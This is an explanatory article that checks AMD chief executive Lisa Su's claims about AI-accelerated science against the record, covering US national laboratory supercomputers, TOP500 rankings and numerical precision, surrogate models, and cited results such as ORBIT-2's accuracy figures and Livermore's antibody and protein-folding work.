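# Lisa Su on AI for science and the AMD-powered supercomputers of the US national laboratories

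## Which supercomputers does Lisa Su mean, and how is their speed measured?

Lisa Su, an electrical engineer by training, is the chair and chief executive of AMD, an American company that designs computer chips. According to Fox Business' *Lisa Su says AMD is moving at an 'incredible pace'*, she joined AMD in 2012, became its president and chief executive in 2014 and took the chair of its board in 2022. In speeches and testimony to Congress, she argues that combining artificial intelligence with very large supercomputers will speed up scientific discovery, and that government and industry should build those supercomputers together. AMD stands to gain if governments agree with her. Roach (2026), in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, reported that AMD accounted for over 40% of the November 2026 TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers by measured speed, and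 put its current deal with the US Department of Energy at $1 billion.

Su bases most of her argument on Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. In *Testimony for the Record*, Su (2025) told the Senate Commerce Committee that they were "critical infrastructure for U.S. national security and scientific leadership". In her January 2026 keynote at the CES trade show, transcribed in Rev's *AMD at CES 2026* (2026), she also mentioned LUMI in Finland, a machine at the Italian energy company Eni, and two newer Oak Ridge projects, Lux and Discovery. Lux is now running, and Discovery should follow in 2028.

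The Department of Energy owns the two laboratories and hires contractors to run them; UT-Battelle, for example, manages Oak Ridge (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2025). The laboratories use supercomputers mainly for simulation, which is computing a system's behaviour from the equations that describe it. To simulate hot gas moving through a turbine, a researcher divides the space inside the turbine into millions or billions of small cells, then calculates the state of every cell at one instant after another. A single chip would take too long, so a supercomputer splits the cells among thousands of nodes, each a computer with its own processors and memory. A fast network passes values between nodes that hold neighbouring cells.

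Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built both Frontier and El Capitan, and AMD supplied their processors. Laboratory staff run the machines, but most of Frontier's users are scientists from elsewhere. By mid-2023, Frontier had more than 1,200 users working on more than 160 problems, according to Friends of Oak Ridge National Laboratory (FORNL, 2023).

### Frontier and El Capitan

Frontier is the older machine, and it is used mainly for unclassified research in fields such as fusion, medicine and climate. Each of its nodes has one AMD EPYC processor, a general-purpose CPU, and four AMD Instinct MI250X accelerators (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, 2022). The accelerators are GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel, and they supply most of the computing power. In May 2022 Frontier took first place on the TOP500 list with 1.1 exaflops. One exaflop is a billion billion (10^18) arithmetic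 operations per second, and Oak Ridge counts Frontier as the first machine to reach that speed.

Su told the senators in her testimony that Frontier "went into operation" in 2021, which is too early by any of the usual definitions. The first measured exaflop came in May 2022, and full user operations began in April 2023. AMD's *From CES 2026 to Yottaflops* (2026) also gives 2022. The error doesn't affect her argument, but anyone quoting the testimony should correct it.

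El Capitan belongs to a different part of the department, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons. The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992, so scientists must use simulations to learn much of what a test would have shown. In 1995 the country launched the Stockpile Stewardship Program to keep the weapons safe and working without tests, and the Department of Energy's *NNSA and Livermore Lab achieve milestone with El Capitan* presents the machine as the product of that effort. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024), the core mission is to maintain an ageing stockpile while developing two new warheads, the W87-1 and the W93. The laboratory also plans to use AI for purposes ranging from materials discovery to assistants trained on classified data.

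El Capitan is used mainly for weapons work, and much of what it does is secret. It cost $600 million, according to Live Science's *World's fastest supercomputer 'El Capitan' goes online*. Livermore also has a much smaller related system, Tuolumne, for unclassified work. Tom's Hardware's *Tuolumne is El Capitan's Little Brother with 200+ PetaFLOPS Performance* predicted that it would have about a tenth of El Capitan's speed. Su cites El Capitan as a machine for science, but open science gets a limited share of it.

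Sources also disagree on El Capitan's start date. A booklet from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives 2024, which agrees with Su's "late last year", while the laboratory's *Road to El Capitan* gives 2025. Both are defensible, because El Capitan topped the TOP500 in November 2024 with 1.742 exaflops, but a laboratory milestone plan allowed until 30 September 2025 to certify that it was ready to join the classified computing environment.

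Both scores have since gone up. TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System* (2025) gives 1.809 exaflops for El Capitan and 1.353 for Frontier. Frontier's score is almost a quarter higher than at its debut, so a score describes one run on a machine that engineers are still tuning.

### Double precision, low precision and Linpack

An "operation" here is one addition or multiplication, and the time it takes depends on how many digits the numbers have. Double precision, or FP64, stores each number in 64 bits, enough for about 16 significant decimal digits. FP8 uses 8 bits, which can represent at most 256 different values, and FP4 uses 4 bits, which can represent at most 16. One third is stored as 0.3333333333333333 in double precision, but the nearest value is 0.34375 in a common FP8 format and 0.5 in a common FP4 format.

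Most physical simulations need double-precision numbers. Each step uses the previous step's results, so small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Calculations also often depend on the small difference between two large numbers, which coarse rounding erases. AI models tolerate coarse rounding better because they compute many weighted sums in which no single weight matters much, and engineers can rescale groups of numbers to make the best use of the few available values. Shorter numbers also need smaller circuits and less traffic to and from memory, so a chip of a given size can do far more low-precision operations per second than double-precision ones.

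The TOP500 ranks machines by their speed at double precision. In its test, High Performance Linpack, the machine solves a large system of *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns. The standard method takes roughly (2/3)*n*³ operations, and the score is that number divided by the running time. Solving twenty million equations takes about 5.3 × 10^21 operations, which would take Frontier a little over an hour at its listed speed.

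A machine also has a theoretical peak, which is the rated speed of one chip multiplied by the number of chips. Measured speed always falls short of it, because processors spend part of their time waiting for data. El Capitan's peak is 2.821 exaflops, according to Scientific American's *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings*, so its Linpack score is 64% of that peak.

Lux shows how far apart these numbers can lie. Oak Ridge National Laboratory rates each of its AMD MI355X GPUs at 78 teraflops (trillions of operations per second) in double precision and at 5 petaflops, or 5,000 teraflops, in FP8. The laboratory says only that there are "4,000+ GPUs", but its total of 317 petaflops implies about 4,064 of them:

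- 4,064 × 78 teraflops ≈ 317 petaflops at FP64
- 4,064 × 5 petaflops ≈ 20 exaflops at FP8

At FP4, the total doubles again to 40 exaflops. Lux scored 220.79 petaflops on Linpack, about 70% of its double-precision peak, which ranked it 14th in the world in November 2026.

| Speed of Lux | Exaflops |
|---|---|
| FP4, peak | 40 |
| FP8, peak | 20 |
| FP64, peak | 0.317 |
| FP64, measured on Linpack | 0.221 |

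Lux is about six times slower than Frontier on the ranking test (221 petaflops against 1,353), although the 40 exaflops in the first row is about thirty times Frontier's 1.353. The two comparisons differ because the 40 exaflops is a peak at 4 bits, while the ranking results are measurements at 64 bits. Both figures for Lux are correct, and which one matters depends on the job. The last row is the relevant one for a group that wants to simulate a reactor in double precision. For a group training an AI model in FP8, Lux could well be the better machine, and its place on the TOP500 is of little use to them.

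Two other tests cover some of what Linpack misses. HPL-MxP sets a similar problem but lets the machine do much of the arithmetic at lower precision and then refine the answer. El Capitan reached 16.7 exaflops on it in November 2025, nine times its Linpack score. This measured result still can't be compared directly with Lux's 40 exaflops, which is a peak figure. The other test, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), uses equations in which most of the coefficients are zero, as in many real simulations, and the processors spend most of their time fetching data. El Capitan reached 17.41 petaflops on it, about 1% of its Linpack speed, which was enough for first place at the time. Users whose programs resemble HPCG can therefore expect speeds far below an exaflop.

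### The "two fastest" claim

Su told the Senate in May 2025 that AMD "now powers the world's two fastest supercomputers", and she repeated the claim at CES on 5 January 2026. The latest TOP500 list on both occasions ranked El Capitan first and Frontier second, so she was right by the usual measure.

The claim stopped being true on 23 June 2026, when a Chinese machine called LineShine entered the TOP500 list in first place. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reported its speed as 2.198 exaflops, about 80% of its theoretical peak. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, was 21.5% faster than El Capitan. It was the first Chinese computer to lead the ranking since 2017, according to the Associated Press (2026).

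LineShine runs on some 45,000 Chinese-designed LX2 CPUs, each with 304 cores, and has no GPUs. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, credits the design to the Shenzhen centre and Huawei, and sees the approach as a way for China to build a large and fairly simple machine from its own parts, limited mainly by floor space and electricity. Tom's Hardware's *China's LineShine supercomputer dethrones US' El Capitan* puts LineShine's power use at 42.2 megawatts, compared with about 30 for El Capitan, based on that machine's published efficiency.

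The lack of GPUs also limits LineShine's speed at low precision. It scored 7.92 exaflops on HPL-MxP, only 3.6 times its Linpack result and behind El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, an Intel-based machine at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Su argues for combining AI with simulation, and El Capitan was still well ahead of the new leader on the test closest to that combination. But she used "fastest" without qualification, and most listeners would take it to refer to the TOP500.

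The top ten did not change between June and November 2026, according to TOP500 (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) lists the top five in the order below. The speeds for Aurora and JUPITER are from November 2025, and Lux is added for comparison.

| Place, November 2026 | Machine | Site | Main chips | Linpack, exaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
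| 1 | LineShine | Shenzhen, China | LX2 CPUs | 2.198 |
| 2 | El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore, US | AMD | 1.809 |
| 3 | Frontier | Oak Ridge, US | AMD | 1.353 |
| 4 | Aurora | Argonne, US | Intel | 1.012 |
| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Jülich, Germany | Nvidia | 1.000 |
| 14 | Lux | Oak Ridge, US | AMD | 0.221 |

AMD can still say that it powers the two fastest supercomputers in the United States, or the second and third fastest on the list.

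The word "world's" was open to some doubt even in January 2026. The TOP500 covers only machines whose owners submit a result, and Morgan points to two large Chinese systems whose owners never did, OceanLight, with a peak of about 1.5 exaflops, and Tianhe-3A, at 2.05. OceanLight would probably have scored below Frontier. Tianhe-3A's place would depend on how efficiently it runs Linpack. If 2.05 exaflops is its peak, it would score about 1.3 at El Capitan's efficiency, just under Frontier, and about 1.6 at LineShine's, which would push Frontier into third place.

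## What does Su say AI will do for science?

Between May 2025 and July 2026, Su talked about AI and science to five very different audiences. She usually discussed research briefly in a longer talk about AI, the economy or AMD's products, and it was not the main subject of any of these speeches and statements.

Su first addressed the Senate Commerce Committee, for a hearing on 8 May 2025 titled "Winning the AI Race". She wrote that "massive amounts of computing power" underlay "every model, every breakthrough, and every application", and that to lead in AI, "we must lead in the infrastructure that powers it". She spent only a couple of sentences on science, mostly listing fields in which Frontier and El Capitan help. In the rest, she urged government and industry to build faster, keep standards open, make more chips in the United States, train and attract talent, and let other countries buy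 American technology.

At the CES trade show in Las Vegas on 5 January 2026, Su told the audience that "we don't have nearly enough compute". She said the world's AI computing capacity had grown from about one zettaflop (1,000 exaflops) in 2022 to more than 100 in 2025, and needed to grow another hundredfold within five years. She did not state the numerical precision, but these are almost certainly low-precision figures, which are not comparable with TOP500 scores. Near the end, according to Rev's transcript, she turned to research and described a "convergence between traditional high performance computing systems and AI", with examples from Finland, Italy and the American laboratories. In a blog post about the keynote, AMD listed drug discovery and climate modelling among the things the extra capacity would make possible.

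Su made her largest prediction on 28 May 2026 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where she had been a student. In *Commencement address by Lisa Su ’90, SM ’91, PhD ’94*, Su (2026) told the graduating class that AI could "accelerate discovery in every field" and that people might discover more in the next ten years than in the last thirty. She didn't say how to count discoveries, and it is hard to see how anyone could check the prediction.

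She was more careful at London Tech Week in June. TechRadar's *AMD CEO Dr Lisa Su explains how tech will “solve some of …”* (2026) quotes her as saying that "we're early in AI for science" and that "compute actually equates to intelligence". She also announced that AMD would invest up to £2 billion in Britain over five years, partly in scientific research.

The last of the five was AMD's own event in San Francisco on 23 July. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) describes it as a gathering of partners, customers and developers. According to the transcript *Advancing AI 2026* (2026), Su said that people were now solving scientific problems that had seemed impossible only a few years earlier, but added that the industry was still in the "very, very early innings".

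In London, Su's "early" was a caution, since she said AI for science was in a research phase, with most of the results still to come. In San Francisco it sounded more like a reason to buy, because she followed it with charts of rising demand for chips. It can be both, but someone who had heard her say in January that these machines "solve previously impossible problems" might have expected her to sound more confident about science by June.

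### The argument behind the speeches

Su never sets out the whole argument in one place. Put together from the five occasions, it goes roughly like this:

1. Scientists could answer more questions if they had more computing power.
2. Simulation and AI increasingly work together, on the same machines.
3. More of these machines will therefore lead to more discoveries.
4. A country that wants to lead must build them.

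The need for computing power is real, at least in simulation, where researchers can always use a bigger machine to add detail. In the turbine example, the interior is divided into small cells. Halving the width of each cell in all three dimensions gives eight times as many cells. Engineers usually have to halve the time step as well, so the work grows about sixteenfold. By the same rule, a machine a thousand times faster allows cells only five or six times narrower.

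Getting from computing to discovery is harder. A computer can propose ten thousand new compounds in a day, but chemists still have to make them, and a drug has to go through trials in patients. Where lab work is the slowest step, a faster computer mostly adds to the backlog of work waiting to be done in the lab. Su's claim is therefore much stronger for some fields than for others, and she doesn't distinguish between them.

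Su's point about national leadership rests on different grounds. If Finnish forecasters learn to predict storms better on an AMD machine, Americans can use the method too, and Su cites Finland as a success. A government might still want its own machines for the reasons she gave the Senate: weapons work, secret data and keeping its industry competitive. Those reasons justify building computers at home whether or not the computers speed up science in general.

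### The electricity problem

Su had made an earlier form of the argument in February 2023, in a plenary lecture at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), a meeting of chip designers. She focused then on electricity, and asked what it would take to build a zettascale machine, a thousand times faster than an exascale one. Supercomputers were doubling in speed every 1.2 years, according to The Next Platform, but the number of operations they performed per unit of energy was doubling only every 2.2 years, so faster machines needed more electricity.

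AMD (2023) put figures on the trend in a slide for a conference in Germany later that year:

| | Exascale | Zettascale, around 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, gigaflops per watt | 52 | 2,140 |
| Power, megawatts | 21 | 500 |

In this projection, speed increases about 1,000 times and efficiency about 41 times, so the machine needs roughly 24 times as much power. If efficiency didn't improve, it would need about 21 gigawatts, the output of about 21 nuclear power plants. Even with the improvement, it would need half the output of one plant, according to AMD's (2023) simplified version of the chart, which credits Su's lecture. "It's not practical for us to do that," she told the audience.

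Su suggested AI as one way around the problem. The Register's *Unless things change, first zettaflop systems will need nuclear power* (2023) reported her case for "AI surrogate physics models". A surrogate model is an AI model that learns from the results of a simulation and then approximates them with far less computing. Researchers would use it to narrow down the possibilities and run full simulations only for the cases that warranted them, which would reduce the total amount of computing. Here too she said "It's early", adding that much work remained on the algorithms and on how to divide up the problems.

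Two things have changed since that lecture. The first is how much power counts as practical. In San Francisco, Su said that the AI company Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's new Helios racks, and that OpenAI would deploy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD equipment. The 500 megawatts that seemed impractical for one supercomputer is a quarter of Anthropic's maximum. These companies may spread their equipment over many sites, and they have far more money than a national laboratory, so her 2023 judgement, which was about budgets and power supplies rather than physics, may still hold for a public machine.

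The role of AI in the argument has also changed. In 2023 Su presented it as a way to need less computing, but by 2026 it had become the main reason to build a hundred times more. The two positions are compatible if researchers run many more calculations once each one takes less computing, as often happens with gains in efficiency. In that case, there is no reason to expect surrogates to reduce the laboratories' electricity bills.

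### How simulation and AI work together

A worked example shows where the saving comes from. Suppose that engineers want the best shape for a turbine blade and have ten million candidates. Simulating one shape takes 100 node-hours, a node-hour being one hour's use of one node. (The numbers are invented.) Simulating every candidate would take a billion node-hours, so the engineers do this instead:

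1. They simulate 5,000 varied shapes in double precision, which takes 500,000 node-hours. Each run gives them a shape and its result, such as the blade's peak temperature.
2. They train a neural network to predict the result from the shape. They hold some of the runs back, to test the network on shapes it has not seen.
3. They use the trained network, now a surrogate model, to estimate the result for all ten million shapes. Each estimate takes a fraction of a second, often at low precision.
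4. They simulate the 500 most promising shapes in full, for another 50,000 node-hours, then build and test a few of the best.

The total is about 550,000 node-hours plus a little for the network, roughly 1,800 times less than the billion node-hours. In general, with *N* candidates, *n* training runs and *k* final checks, compute falls by a factor of about *N*/(*n* + *k*), as long as the surrogate itself takes almost no compute. The saving is largest with many candidates and a surrogate that can learn from few examples. If the problem is so irregular that the network needs millions of training runs, the saving nearly disappears.

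A surrogate inherits any mistake in the simulation it learned from, and it can fail badly on shapes unlike those in its training data. The shapes with the highest scores also tend to be ones that the surrogate has overrated, so the final check with full simulation is essential. Engineers can add the new results to the training data and repeat the process. But they will miss any excellent shape that the surrogate wrongly ranked near the bottom, because nobody simulates it.

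AMD's *Discovery Through AI* (2025) describes several variations. Researchers can use a surrogate for only the part of a simulation that takes the most computation. In inverse design, researchers specify the properties they want, and a generative model proposes candidates. A digital twin is a model of a real machine or experiment that takes in live sensor data, so operators can test a change on the model first.

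In that article, AMD says AI will "augment, but not replace" traditional simulation. As the steps above show, without simulation there would be no training data, and only experiments could check the answers. AMD adds that many important simulations still need full double precision. Roach (2026) reported the same view a year later in *Researchers ‘recognize that AI will never replace HPC,’ says AMD executive*. HPC, or high-performance computing, is the industry's term for what supercomputers do.

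This position is also convenient for AMD, which sells chips for both jobs. At the San Francisco event Vamsi Boppana, its senior vice president for AI, presented the MI455X for AI at low precision and the MI430X for scientific computing. He rated the MI430X at 288 teraflops in double precision, almost four times the figure for the chips in Lux, and called the pair "two platforms purpose-built for two very different classes of workload". That is slightly at odds with Su's talk of convergence. One project may need both simulation and AI, but AMD is making more specialised chips for the work. The MI430X is something of a compromise, because AMD also intends it for AI.

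Some uses of AI in research involve no simulation. At CES, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Su that AI had started to speed up scientific discovery and gave new mathematical proofs as an example. For that kind of work, a laboratory needs computing power to train and run a general AI model, and double precision hardly matters.

### Does computing power equal intelligence?

Su's London line is a slogan, which she introduced with "I like to say" while explaining why every entrepreneur she meets asks for more computing. But it is the shortest version of her case. If it were literally true, the country with the most chips would have the best AI.

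At AMD's own event, *Advancing AI 2026*, Jack Huynh, who runs the company's computing and graphics group, cited results that count against the literal version. He said an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 80 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and seven months later a Chinese model called Qwen 3.5 scored higher with 9 billion. This shows that good answers have become much cheaper to produce. It is weaker evidence that training has, because developers can train a small model for longer or on the output of a larger one.

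At the same event, Boppana said AMD's new software tools made training 2.4 times faster on average on the same hardware. The figure is AMD's own, from tests it chose, but if it is roughly right, two laboratories with identical machines could get very different amounts of work out of them.

Computing power still matters. By Su's figures, the computing used to train advanced models has grown roughly fivefold a year, and the models have improved along with it. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said on stage with her that more and better compute consistently gave his company better models. One would expect that if the methods stayed the same. A more accurate slogan would be that computing power is one of the main ingredients of AI progress and that its value depends heavily on who is using it. Su's Senate testimony is consistent with this, since talent was one of her five priorities.

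### What she says about risk

Su talks about risk mostly as the risk of falling behind. In her written testimony to the Senate, she warns that American leadership "is not guaranteed" and discusses national security at some length, but she doesn't mention any danger from AI itself there or in the science part of her CES keynote. The settings explain some of this, since companies go to CES to promote their products and the Senate hearing was about winning the AI race.

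The omission matters most in biology. One of her examples at CES was using El Capitan to model how viruses might mutate, so that scientists can design antibody treatments that keep working. Knowing which mutations defeat a treatment helps doctors, but it could also help someone make a more dangerous virus. A secure weapons laboratory is probably a better place than most for such research. But if the same methods spread to machines with thousands of outside users, somebody will have to decide who may run them and who may see the results.

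A more ordinary risk is that scientists will trust a wrong answer from AI. AMD does address this in *Discovery Through AI*, which calls for measuring the uncertainty of AI predictions and checking them against high-precision simulation.

Su came closest to giving a caution of her own at MIT, where she told graduates that AI cannot decide which problems are worth solving and "cannot take responsibility for the outcome". Her prepared text also says that it cannot make hard judgement calls "with imperfect information". Fortune's version of the speech, which MIT News (2026) reproduces, instead has "when the data is not there", which fairly describes where surrogate models tend to fail. Her remedy was people with judgement and a sense of purpose. She didn't discuss what a laboratory should do when those people disagree or when a model's error goes unnoticed.

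## Do the scientific results she cites hold up?

In the science part of her CES keynote, Su covered four projects in about a minute: a weather model called ORBIT-2 on Frontier, virus and antibody research on El Capitan, climate modelling on LUMI, and work on batteries and fuels at Eni. The most striking number was for ORBIT-2, which Su credits in Rev's transcript with "unprecedented forecasting detail with nearly 99% accuracy". ORBIT-2 is serious work, but it doesn't make forecasts by itself, and the 99% is almost certainly not the share of forecasts that come true.

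### What ORBIT-2 does

A weather or climate model gives each cell of the atmosphere one temperature and one amount of rain. If the cells are 28 km wide, a town in a valley and the mountain above it may have the same values. Filling in the missing detail is called downscaling, and ORBIT-2 is an AI model that does it. In its main tests, it turned maps with 28 km cells into maps with 7 km cells, producing sixteen values for every one it received. Many different fine maps fit the same coarse one, so the model has to learn from past weather which is most likely.

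ORBIT-2 doesn't predict how the weather will change over time, which an earlier Oak Ridge model, ORBIT, does (Wang, Choi and colleagues, *ORBIT-2*, 2025). The plan is to forecast up to 30 days ahead with ORBIT and then add local detail with ORBIT-2 (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *Training on Frontier delivers faster, more precise AI weather forecasts*, 2025). If the forecast puts a storm in the wrong state, ORBIT-2 will add detail to the storm without correcting its location.

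ORBIT-2 is a vision transformer, a type of neural network that cuts an image into patches and compares every patch with every other. Halving the width of the cells gives four times as many patches and sixteen times as many comparisons, so fine global maps quickly become unaffordable. The team got around this in two ways:

- The network makes its comparisons on the coarse map. A much cheaper set of calculations stretches that map to full size, and the network only has to predict the correction. On one small task this made training 660 times faster.
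- For large maps, the software cuts the map into tiles, gives each tile to a different GPU and compares patches only within a tile. The tiles overlap slightly so that the edges match. Little is lost, because the fine pattern of rain in Tennessee depends hardly at all on the map of Oregon.

The largest version has 10 billion parameters. The team ran its training on 65,536 GPUs at 4.1 exaflops, counting each of Frontier's MI250X accelerators as two GPUs. The arithmetic was mostly in a 16-bit format, so the speed isn't comparable with Frontier's Linpack score.

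ORBIT-2 is a fair example of the convergence of AI and simulation that Su talks about. Much of the AI model's training data came from ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with numerical simulation.

### What "nearly 99% accuracy" means

The phrase seems to have come from the laboratory. Two months before CES, lead author Xiao Wang spoke of "close to 99 percent accuracy" in Oak Ridge's article. The paper reports several accuracy scores, none of which is a percentage of correct forecasts. The score that matches the 99 percent figure is R², at 0.98 to 0.99. *Best Paper Award at SC25* (2026), from E3SM, the Department of Energy's climate-modelling project, lists both "~99% accuracy" and the same R² range.

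R² compares a model's errors with the natural spread of the thing it predicts:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

A score of 1 is perfect, and always guessing the average scores 0. Here is an invented example with five places:

| Actual temperature, °C | Predicted, °C | Error |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −9 | +1 |
| 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 10 | 11 | +1 |
| 20 | 18 | −2 |
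| 30 | 30 | 0 |

The squared errors add up to 10. The average temperature is 10 °C, and the squared differences from it add up to 1,000, so R² is 0.99. Only one of the five predictions is exactly right, and two are off by 2 degrees. If the actual temperatures were 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 °C and the errors stayed the same, the squared differences would add up to only 10, and R² would fall to 0. Temperatures across the United States vary widely over a whole year, which makes a high R² much easier to get.

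These are the paper's results at 7 km. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, and for rain it is on a logarithmic scale.

| Task | Parameters | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US daily minimum temperature | 9.5 million | 0.991 | 3.8 °C |
| US daily minimum temperature | 126 million | 0.999 | 0.5 °C |
| US rain and snow | 9.5 million | 0.975 | 0.146 |
| US rain and snow | 126 million | 0.979 | 0.135 |
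| Global rain and snow | 9.5 million | 0.986 | 0.098 |
| Global rain and snow | 126 million | 0.986 | 0.099 |

The model in the first row is "99% accurate" in Su's sense, but it is typically wrong by 3.8 °C, enough to miss a frost. The larger model's typical error of half a degree is very good, but the two models have nearly the same R².

The two temperature rows don't fit the formula above. If they did, the smaller model's score would fall short of 1 by about 57 times as much as the larger model's, but the actual ratio is closer to nine. The team may have used the squared correlation, which often goes by the same name. It ignores any constant error, so a map that was 4 degrees too warm everywhere could still score a perfect 1.

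The tests were also easier than forecasting. For the United States, the model received a 28 km version of the observations and was scored against the 7 km version. That is a reasonable way to test sharpening, but forecasters don't have observations of the weather they are predicting. In a harder test in the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues gave the model only ERA5 data for the whole world, without retraining it for the task, and compared its rain maps with satellite observations. R² was 0.90. For the final version, they retrained the model on the satellite data and included a coarse copy of those data in the input, and R² rose to 0.986.

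### Did ORBIT-2 need an exascale machine?

Wang and colleagues report accuracy scores only for the two smallest versions of the model, not for the 1-billion- and 10-billion-parameter versions. They also report none for 0.9 km, the finest resolution they advertise. They reached that resolution with the smallest version, on 128 GPUs, in a test of how large a map the software could handle.

So the run on most of Frontier showed that AI training can use a machine of that size efficiently, but not that the biggest model produces better weather maps. A bigger model may well help, as it did with American temperatures, but thirteen times as many parameters made no difference for global rain. The best result in the table came from a model about eighty times smaller than the one run on most of Frontier.

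The clearest gain is speed after training. On a single Frontier node, the smallest model sharpens a global map in about 4 milliseconds and the largest in about half a second, whereas a conventional simulation may take days or weeks on a large supercomputer. Oak Ridge is working with the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, to forecast water levels and plan releases from its dams. According to the paper, ORBIT-2 needs thorough testing in real operations before wide use, partly because it doesn't strictly obey physical laws such as the conservation of energy.

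Other researchers rate the work highly. It won the best paper award at SC25, the main supercomputing conference of 2025, and was a finalist for the Gordon Bell climate prize. The climate prize went to a conventional simulation of the whole Earth system with grid points 1.25 km apart, according to insideHPC's *At SC25, 26-Member Team Wins ACM Gordon Bell Prize for Full Earth* (2025). The winners used Alps and JUPITER, two European machines with Nvidia chips.

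### Antibodies at Livermore

Su's example for El Capitan was the work on virus mutations and antibodies. Livermore has good results of this kind, but the best-documented ones came from an older machine.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Active Learning for Rapid Design of Vaccines and Antibodies* describes how a team used computers to redesign the antibody COV2-2130 in a matter of weeks. COV2-2130 is one of the two antibodies in AstraZeneca's Covid drug Evusheld, and it lost much of its effect when the Omicron variant appeared. Two of the new designs strongly neutralized the first Omicron strains, and also worked against the earlier Delta variant and several later strains. The computing took one million GPU hours on Sierra, El Capitan's predecessor, according to Medical Xpress (2024). El Capitan has 44,544 accelerators, so it could in principle do the same work in about a day, even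 if each accelerator were no faster than one of Sierra's GPUs.

By the time the results came out in 2024, the virus had evolved, and the redesigned antibodies were not potent against the newest strains. The team had by then modified a different antibody to neutralize 22 variants, including some that might arise in future. Neutralization in the laboratory is much stronger evidence than a computer's prediction, but it is far from proof that a drug protects patients.

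Experiments also supplied some of the knowledge about mutations. In a later project, Livermore researchers and their partners worked on AZD3152, an antibody for people with weakened immune systems. They first tested many viral mutations in the laboratory to find those that would defeat the antibody, then redesigned it in two rounds with structural modelling and machine learning. Because AI, simulation and experiment all contributed, this is a better example of the convergence Su describes than ORBIT-2, regardless of which machine was used.

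### Forty-one million protein structures

Su left El Capitan's best-documented biology run out of the keynote, though AMD uses it as an example in *Discovery Through AI*. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Finding the shape by experiment is slow, but AI models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predict it from the amino acid sequence. In the ElMerFold project, Livermore, AMD and Columbia University used an open model, OpenFold2, to predict more than 41 million structures.

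The run used 43,200 of El Capitan's accelerators and sustained about 2,400 structures a second, according to Pleasanton Weekly's *What's cooking at the Livermore lab* (2025). At that rate, 41 million structures take a little under five hours. Dryden and Van Essen (2025), in *ElMerFold*, report that their software changes made the process 17 times faster than the original version.

The purpose was to produce training data for a newer model, OpenFold3. Laboratories had supplied only about 200,000 structures for the training set, too few for a modern model, so the team had an older model, OpenFold2, predict millions more, a technique called distillation. The software scores the quality of its predictions, but nobody has measured the structures of 41 million proteins to check them. OpenFold3 may also reproduce OpenFold2's mistakes, so the experimental structures are still very important.

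Some of this computing would have been unnecessary under a more generous licence. AlphaFold 3 was the leading model, but its licence forbids using it for distillation, and its makers had not released the training code. The work still benefits the public, because anyone can use the OpenFold models.

El Capitan may not do much more of this kind of research. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Protein-Folding Workflow* (2025) notes that the run took place before the machine switched to national security work. The run also served as a stress test, and the laboratory credits it with exposing hardware bottlenecks that engineers could then fix.

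### LUMI and Eni

Su claimed that LUMI had cut "climate model update times" by more than 85%, enabling earlier warnings of extreme weather. The figure probably comes from AMD's *Three Ways the LUMI Supercomputer is Changing the World* (2025). According to AMD, climate scientists used to update their projections every seven to ten years and can now do it every year with Destination Earth, a European project that simulates the planet. Going from seven years to one is a cut of 86%.

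If that is the source, the number describes how often scientists publish long-range projections and has little to do with storm warnings for next week. Money and organisation must also account for some of the change, since a faster computer alone doesn't make anyone publish every year. The work is mostly simulation, at a resolution of about 5 km. CSC (2026), the Finnish computing centre that leads the climate part of the project, announced a new set of simulations in May 2026. In an earlier announcement, CSC presented AI as the next phase.

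Su said Eni was using its machine "to develop longer lasting batteries and cleaner fuels", but she gave no result to check.

### What faster computers can't speed up

Livermore's antibody plans show where the limit lies. Dryden and Van Essen put the traditional development time at four to six months and the target at about four weeks. Even in the faster version, somebody has to manufacture the most promising designs and test them. Suppose that a project takes 20 weeks, of which 12 are computing and 8 are laboratory work. (These numbers are invented.) A computer 1,000 times faster cuts the 12 weeks to about two hours, but the project still takes 8 weeks, so it is only 2.5 times faster overall. In general, if computing takes up a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by

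1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. However fast the machine is, the gain cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*). AI could raise that limit by choosing better experiments, so that the laboratory needs fewer of them. This is probably AI's most valuable contribution in biology, and it depends at least as much on the quality of the predictions as on the size of the computer.

Scarce data is another limit. ORBIT-2's American temperature tests used daily records from 1980 to 2022, fewer than 15,000 days, and more computing power cannot add observations of past weather. Downscaling could help most in regions with the fewest weather stations, but its results are also hardest to check there.

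Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, joined Su on stage at CES to promote the Genesis Mission, the government's programme to speed up research with AI, supercomputers and laboratory data. He said its goal was "doubling the productivity and impact of American science within a decade", which requires growth of about 7% a year. Su's prediction at MIT that ten years would bring thirty years' worth of discoveries is bolder, since it requires an average rate at least three times the old one. Counting outputs would be a poor test of either the goal or the prediction. ElMerFold multiplied the number of structures in the experimental training set by two hundred, but biologists' knowledge of proteins didn't grow by the same factor.

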